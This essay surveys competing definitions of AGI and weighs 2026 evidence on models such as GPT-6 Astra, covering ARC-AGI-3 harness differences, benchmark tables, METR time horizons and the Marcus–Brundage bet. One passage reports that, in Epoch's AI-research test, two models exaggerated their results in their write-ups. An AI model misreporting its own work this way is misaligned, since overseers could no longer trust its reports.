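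The levels show how far apart different definitions of AGI are. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that standard at "Emerging" and the one in OpenAI's Charter at "Exceptional", three levels higher.

The grid is more precise about performance than about generality. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks or decide what share of them a system must pass, though they expected a very high percentage. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality also comes in degrees and that two columns are too few. They proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

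### From tasks to mental faculties

Google DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), filled in part of what was missing by dividing thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

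Their procedure has three steps. Evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it can't have seen in training. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the adults the system beats on each faculty and present the ten percentages as a profile.

They overstate what it means for a system to score above the human median on all ten faculties. They write that such a system matches the abilities of at least half the people in the sample, but the half it outscores is different for each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all of them. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half. For the same reason, few people would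 score above the median on all ten.

Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point. When they published it, good tests didn't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on which test results rise and fall together in people.

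| Ability | What a test might ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list while changing it | 2 | 4 |
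| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech or keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

One retrieval question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign. The right answer is that he never fought one.

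These results are from October 2025 and cover only two models, and the measurement is less precise than the percentages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks and gave examples rather than writing a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, and two graders may reasonably arrive at different totals. This makes the definition harder to game, but it also makes scores harder to compare. The examples are also specific to English, and the definition excludes physical skills.

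### Which humans?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is to summarise a contract written in French, a system with schoolroom French would beat most people in a representative sample of American adults, because most of them couldn't read the contract. Under Morris and colleagues' older framework, the system would have to match the median reader of French. That framework therefore sets a much higher bar on specialised tasks.

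The bar for "Competent AGI" is strange when applied to most cognitive tasks at once, because no one person is as good as the median practitioner at translation, tax law, anaesthetics and bridge design. A system that met it would be closer to the staff of a large institution than to the decent employee the term suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their standard is one well-educated person, not everyone's knowledge combined. But they also explain that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Hassabis's comparison with the best person in each field is even more demanding.

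### Which tasks?

The frameworks also disagree about whether to test work or the abilities behind it. Nilsson chose work, and Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value in real life, including open-ended ones that are hard to grade. Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities, and state that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

Tests of work are easier to interpret than tests of ability. If a system runs a payroll for a year without mistakes, an employer has good evidence that it can do that job, but not that it could run a warehouse. Tests of ability could cover more tasks with fewer questions, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. This may not be true of machines. A person who rotates shapes well in their head can probably also pack a car boot, but a model could have learned the test from thousands of similar puzzles. Morris and colleagues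 warned that many psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to show how the faculties they describe relate to performance in real jobs.

No list of tasks can be complete, and developers can train on any list they have seen. Morris and colleagues therefore proposed a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. They also pointed out that a claim of AGI is easier to refute than to establish, because a tester only needs to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

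### What tools, and how much time?

If a harness saves notes and feeds them back to an AI model, it is unclear whether those notes should count as the system's memory. A person who forgets everything overnight but keeps an excellent diary could similarly get through a good deal of office work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness. They say the same of letting a model search the internet for facts it can't recall reliably. In their view, such workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

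Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, meaning the model and the software around it (the harness), because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when it has better software, as if a person became more intelligent by using a calculator. They also note that a history test measures search rather than memory if the system can look up the answers. At a minimum, they would give the people in the comparison the same tools.

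Both positions make sense, but for different purposes. A manager deciding whether to hand over a project should test the system with its notes and search tools, while a researcher trying to find out why the project failed in its third week needs to test memory separately.

The time allowed can affect whether a system matches humans as much as the tools allowed. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad programs needed up to three days for some problems, while the school students they were compared with had two sessions of four and a half hours. A fair comparison might limit hours, money or the number of attempts, and the choice of limit affects which competitor is favoured.

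The amount of human help matters too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that Hendrycks and colleagues specify their comparison group well but don't settle whether answering prompts is enough. A system might do each step of a project perfectly when asked but never start the next step on its own.

### How to combine the scores

Suppose everyone agrees on the people, tasks, tools and time. System A scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. System B scores 85 on all ten.

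| Way of combining | System A | System B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 91 | 85 | A |
| Geometric mean | about 79 | 85 | B |
| Harmonic mean | about 53 | 85 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 85 | B |

The arithmetic mean for A is (9 × 100 + 10) / 10, or 91. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 100 × 0.1^(1/10), or about 79.4.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) treats all four rules as cases of the generalised mean, ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p), where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. The lower p is, the less strengths make up for weaknesses. Systems A and B tie when p is about 0.35, so which one ranks higher depends on whether p is set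 above or below that value.

Even with the arithmetic mean, changing the weights or the list of abilities can reverse the result. If the tenth ability counts for 20% of the total instead of 10%, A's score drops to 82. If psychologists decide that the tenth ability is really two abilities and A scores 10 on both, its average over eleven abilities is about 84. Researchers already divide abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two of their ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues have a single faculty for memory and another for learning.

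The right rule for combining scores depends on whether the abilities can replace one another. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Using the minimum instead would hide a system's strengths. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories after a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. His general intelligence would be near zero if measured by the minimum, although he still did well on IQ tests. He needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, yet he would look nearly unimpaired if his scores were averaged.

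Fourati proposes averaging the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. This hides the choice of p without removing it, since someone still has to pick the range. The result also depends on how zeros are treated. GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean exactly 0, but Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing it with 1% instead gives a geometric mean of about 39% for the published profile.

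Others use thresholds instead of averages. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of tests meets the threshold, which favours B. Morris and colleagues require a minimum standard on "most" tasks, which favours A if "most" means nine in ten and B if it means all.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no choice of tasks is neutral, so "general" has no meaning until someone specifies how often each task comes up. Majumdar starts with an agent's average score, weighted by those frequencies and measured under specified limits on computing, memory, practice, time and tools. An agent counts as AGI relative to those choices if it also meets nine conditions, such as succeeding on most tasks, learning new ones quickly and accurately judging its own chances of success.

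System A's average depends on how often tasks need its weak ability. It averages 91 if 10% of tasks need that ability and 55 if half do.

Majumdar's first theorem states that an agent can be AGI under one set of task frequencies and fail under another. The proof uses two worlds, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. The proof is valid, but nobody would use either world to test generality. It leaves open whether two sensible mixes of tasks would ever give different results, and for system B they never would.

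Majumdar presents the second theorem as showing that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's status as AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks, and an agent fails on 4%. The agent would lose its status only if the mix shifted by more than 6 percentage points towards tasks it fails. Only an agent already at the allowed failure rate is as fragile as Majumdar suggests. A related theorem, that robustness to every kind of disturbance is impossible, has a similar gap, since its last step works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

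Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average across all mixes equals its score on its worst task, which is 85 for system B and 10 for system A. Majumdar presents this theorem as ruling out any AGI that doesn't depend on the mix, but it is more useful for establishing a minimum score. A developer could truthfully claim that B scores at least 85 under any mix of the listed tasks, though the claim would still depend on which tasks are listed.

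The last group of results concerns checking whether an agent is AGI. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, to conclude that no program can correctly determine this for every possible agent by examining its code. An agent can't reliably certify itself this way either, so Majumdar infers that plans for AI self-improvement fail if they depend on such certification.

But an evaluator can learn about one program without being able to judge every possible program perfectly. If the list of tasks is finite and each trial has a time limit, the evaluator can run them all, or a random sample if there are too many. If a system passes all 300 tasks in a random sample, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of tasks in that mix. Developers who use AI to build better AI also need only evidence that the new model is an improvement, not proof that it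 is AGI.

Majumdar's main conclusion is sound, partly because the definition already contained it. "General", like "tall", means little without a comparison group but is usable with one. A forecast of AGI by a certain year is therefore incomplete without a list of tasks and a pass mark. Majumdar overstates the problem by calling such forecasts category errors, because a forecaster can supply the list and the pass mark.

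### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The argument so far has assumed that people are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied this on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the phrase is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

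While at Meta, LeCun had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, and spoke of advanced machine intelligence instead.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and large AI models both roughly meet that standard. He also found it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

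According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He accepted that the brain could in theory compute anything, but said it was extremely inefficient at most problems.

Hassabis's theoretical argument is weaker than his examples. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1982 could also run any program, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. A person differs from that computer in how much they can learn in an ordinary lifetime, and LeCun is right that, within limits like these, people are much better at some things than others. But the inventions Hassabis listed are good evidence that the human range is still very wide, even if it covers only a tiny part of everything a machine could compute.

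The dispute also matters less to the companies' goal than its tone suggests. A machine can match people at what people do, whether or not one calls that range "general". LeCun seems to agree. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as accepting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he describes intelligence as solving new problems without prior training, which is close to Chollet's definition and not far from Hassabis's emphasis on learning.

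### When a vague goal is good enough

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) concludes from these problems that the field should drop the goal. The usual reply is that vague concepts often guide good work. Doctors, for example, can set a broken leg without an exact definition of health. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that once a system has passed a very broad and growing set of tasks, any undiscovered failures will be too unusual to matter much in practice.

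The reply works when the competing definitions recommend the same next step. In 2025, GPT-5 couldn't store new long-term memories. Chollet, Hassabis, Burnell and Hendrycks disagree about much else, but all of them would count better learning as progress, so a laboratory could work on it without settling what AGI is. The definitions disagree about robotics. Hassabis's standard includes physical skill, which also counts as paid work under OpenAI's Charter, but Morris and colleagues make it optional and Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out. A laboratory with a limited budget therefore can't use the term "AGI" to decide whether to build robots.

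Toner's comparison of AGI to a cloud suggests that an exact boundary becomes useful only when systems get close to it. The boundary matters most when money or legal rights depend on which side a system falls, as they did under the AGI clause. Similarly, doctors need a specific test when an insurer asks whether a patient is well enough to work, even if "health" remains vague.

Anyone who announces or predicts AGI therefore has to choose a definition before seeing the results. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by two of Hendrycks's co-authors, defends theirs only on the grounds that a precise specification lets people argue about the same thing. It doesn't claim that the definition captures what other people mean by AGI. System A's developer could still choose the arithmetic mean and system B's the minimum, but each would have to state that choice.

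## Is the goal realistic, and how close are AI systems to it?

By late 2026, the best AI systems met the looser definitions of AGI but not the strictest ones. They could solve research problems in mathematics and learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, but they scored much lower on some tests of everyday professional work. Much of the argument over whether AGI had arrived was about what the term means. The factual disagreements were about how reliably AI systems worked, whether they kept learning on the job, and how soon they would manage physical work.

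### Who said that AGI had arrived

Heath reported Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of the year (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, TIME, 26 August 2026). Outsiders would have trouble checking this, because "internally" means before any public release. Altman had also told a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra, was already near the threshold (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). On another podcast, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" (quoted in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026).

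At a preview of Astra for important customers, Sam Altman said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

Brockman made the best-known claim at the press briefing on 3 September, when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment. According to Fortune (2026), he now thought it had come in bits and pieces, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

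Brockman almost certainly made his firmest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", at the briefing. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) credits it to his interview with Stratechery, but the published text of that interview doesn't contain it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes it in a report on the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites the *Washington Post* for a shorter version that he gave to reporters.

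Brockman was vaguer in his Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now" and that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim wrong.

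It was also Huang's second announcement of the year. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had offered him an unusual test: whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. In September, Huang gave no test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI's official account was more careful than either man, listing Astra's benchmark scores without using the term AGI (The Next Web, 2026).

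### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most impressive of those scores was on ARC-AGI-3, the third set of puzzles in the series that Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

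In the Standard harness, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software compresses the record when it gets too long.

Suppose a model playing a game discovers on move 12 that a lever opens a door only after someone picks up a key. In the Standard harness, the model has to rediscover this if it didn't write it down, but in the Provider Adapter harness, it can continue from its earlier reasoning.

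| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra could keep its reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference to its score. When it had to rely on notes, its score was much lower and depended heavily on the setting. For some reason, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was deciding what to write down.

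The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol. But the Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

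The human comparison is also better designed than most. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra, running at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This measure is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, and the result contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that machines would still need more exploration than people even when they won.

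A good harness can do as much for other models. Strands Agents, a team that develops an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software and 30.16% without it. So a near-perfect score is better evidence that several of 2026's models could learn games like these once they had good software for remembering than that Astra alone had reached a new level of ability.

ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", though it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, whereas a new employee has to learn from colleagues who contradict each other, about a job whose purpose may change. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra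 can't.

### High marks in mathematics, lower marks at work

The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, are very uneven.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same with recently discovered flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
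| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer, with credit for partial success | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra has also done new mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

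A few days later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only partly of what Astra can do.

A system that can do this scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Part of the reason is probably that a computer can grade mathematics during training, while it is much harder to check whether an agent has handled a customer's complaint sensibly, or updated the right record and left the others alone.

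But the gap is easy to overinterpret, because test designers choose how hard to make a test and OpenAI didn't publish a human score for comparison. A score of 41.4% would be excellent if skilled people averaged 30%. Astra also more than doubled its predecessor's result, so the weakness may not last long.

The two ExploitBench results give more reason to doubt that a high score measures general ability. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen some of the older flaws during training, so it built a new version from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. The newer flaws may have been harder, but familiarity with the older ones could explain part of the difference. Astra still scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so most of its improvement there can't come from memory.

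Astra wasn't clearly the most capable model of its day either. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If Astra's general ability made it the first AGI, Fable 5.1 seems to qualify as AGI too.

### Tests built from real jobs

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by paid work, so the most relevant test would compare a system with people doing that work. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, but left it out of the Astra announcement, as TechRepublic noticed.

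For GDPval, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. Astra's result is missing, but it would be surprising if a newer model had done worse.

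Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. Its 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product animations and video games, came from freelancers, who had needed an average of about 29 hours for each. Graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agents' work. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

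The two studies tested models from the same season, so progress can't explain the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%, but the tasks were different. GDPval tasks come with the relevant documents and end after one round of work. A freelance project may involve several file types and special software, and one serious mistake can make the whole project unusable. A company that wanted to replace a person would need AI that could handle work more like the freelance projects.

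Both sets of results are too old to settle how good AI systems are in late 2026. They are still a reason to be careful with the claim that "AI matches experts at work", which could have seemed roughly true or badly false in the same month, depending on which set of results was used.

### Reliability over long tasks

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI system try the same ones. They fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to how long each task took a person. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

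In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour with 50% reliability, but only about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. METR also found that the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach a full working day by late 2026, and by then agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person at least that long.

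A simple model shows why long tasks are hard to complete reliably. Suppose a system has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute, and a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(t/8). It would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 2.6 hours, but a 99% chance only for tasks of about seven minutes or less.

Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the model sometimes underestimates them. It overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon rather than the predicted third. In either case, an employer who needs work to be right 99 times out of 100 can safely delegate only much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

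Unreliability matters more in some jobs than in others. A mathematician can let an agent fail 20 times if a computer can check each proof and find the correct one, but a travel agent can't book 20 wrong flights before the right one. An unreliable system is therefore useful when its work is easy to check, which helps explain why AI's greatest successes have come in mathematics and programming.

### Newer models, and a test of invention

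Within about two months of Brockman's announcement, newer models had outscored GPT-6 Astra on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and six days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so those five points would have taken more than four months at that rate. The index doesn't define a human-level score, so it can show how fast systems are improving but not how far they are from human level.

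Epoch also tested whether models can do AI research, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans rely on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

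Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results aren't a fair comparison. Epoch's test covers one invention, and the percentages would probably differ for another. Still, it suggests that models can help researchers a great deal, as they evidently do at Anthropic, without being able to take over the hardest part. Someone would also need to check the work of an automated researcher that misreports its findings.

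### Is something essential missing?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities.

In people, language and reasoning are separate enough that someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. They can also use other programs to make up for their weaknesses. By his account, Astra is more skilled than the AGIs that came before it.

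Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, disagrees with Agüera y Arcas because of how today's systems learn. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Language models are trained on vastly more text than people read, and the two differ over whether that disqualifies the models.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about definitions, though ARC-AGI-3 complicates Bach's side a little. Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people did, but only after a training run on more than 100,000 processors. Whether that makes it an efficient learner depends on whether the comparison includes that training.

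Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He finds it useful but thinks it still lacks a creative spark. His assessment conflicts with Altman's prediction that Astra would invent things that matter.

The prime-number results are evidence against Goertzel's view, because very few people could have produced them at any speed. They don't quite refute it, because finding a better bound for a known problem is different from thinking of a new problem, which Hassabis's standard for AGI also requires. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to use as evidence for either side. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

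Marcus has offered something more definite than a missing spark. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, made a bet about ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In short, they were:

| Kind of task | What AI would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding | Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters |
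| Understanding | Do the same for a new novel |
| Reliable writing | Write lively biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
| Reliable writing | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| Learning | Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Programming | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| Mathematics | Translate any published proof into a form a computer can check |
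| Prize-level work | Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Prize-level work | Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar |
| Prize-level work | Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize |

AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. By September 2026, Astra had made progress on several of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, though its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes is an example of the mathematical task.

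Forrester, a research firm, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It is right about the tasks. Only seven are below prize level, so a system needs at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to reach eight, and most people of ordinary intelligence will never produce any of those.

The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker. Forrester points out that Marcus helped write a different definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues with its ten abilities, and then turned to the tasks in the bet. But the bet came about ten months before that definition. Marcus may have been inconsistent, but he didn't make up a harder test because Astra had passed an easier one.

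### Which disagreements are about facts?

GPT-6 Astra's results are the same whichever definition one prefers, yet they lead to different answers.

| Definition | Had Astra met it? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas's generality | Yes, and so had earlier models | It could attempt an open-ended range of requests |
| Altman's of 2025, human level in many fields | Yes | It had expert-level results in several fields |
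| The Charter's, better than people at most valuable work | Not shown | OpenAI published no comparison across most paid work |
| ARC Prize's, learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | ARC Prize tested only one kind of game |
| Eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not shown | Nobody had judged it on all ten |
| Hassabis's, every human cognitive ability | No | It had no physical skills |

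Brockman and Hassabis could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She concluded that Astra hadn't achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her conclusion goes a bit too far, because without a stable definition nobody could say that Astra had failed either. Evidence can still support or undermine each claim in the table.

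More evidence would help with the middle three rows. A good test of the Charter's definition would sample whole jobs, not only the parts that fit in a prompt, and give people and machines the same deadlines. Evaluators would also need to record how often a supervisor had to step in. Otherwise, a system that completes 90% of a job could look almost ready to work alone even if it still occupied a supervisor all day.

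### Learning that lasts

Employees usually avoid repeating a mistake they made months earlier, but a language model's parameters don't ordinarily change while people are using it, so anything it learns from a customer has to be stored in notes, saved conversations or some other record. Ben Thompson, who interviews technology executives for Stratechery, asked Brockman whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously.

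Brockman thought it matters whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, but not whether it stores what it learns in its parameters or in a scratchpad. OpenAI has built Astra's memory for long programming jobs in keeping with this view. Astra writes notes when its working memory fills up, and can search earlier parts of the conversation for details the notes left out.

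That is a sensible position, and a user who gets the right result has little reason to care how it happened. But notes preserve only what their author thought worth writing down. A surgeon can read excellent notes about a thousand operations and still lack the skill of somebody who has performed them. The drop from 99.9% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra's own notes were a poor substitute for its full reasoning, even over a single game.

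A fairly simple experiment could resolve much of this factual dispute. A company could give the same job to an agent with notes and a new employee for six months, and measure how much each improves. If the agent improves as much as the person, Brockman is right that the mechanism doesn't matter. An afternoon-long test can't measure this improvement, however difficult its questions are.

### Physical work

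Physical work is a clearer gap. Astra can operate software that designs a circuit board or a gearbox, but several proposed tests of general intelligence listed by AGI Society need a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra's launch results don't include any physical tests like this.

Altman expects robots to have a moment like ChatGPT's launch within two or three years, according to 龙. He may be right, but ChatGPT's launch brought language models to public attention without making them reliable. A robot's mistakes can also be harder to undo, since a program can rewrite a bad paragraph in seconds but a robot that drops a patient can't reverse the injury.

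This delays AGI by Hassabis's definition, but not necessarily by the Charter's. The gap matters more for the practical promise of freeing people from most routine labour, because people would still have to do jobs such as cleaning hospitals.

### How good have the forecasts been?

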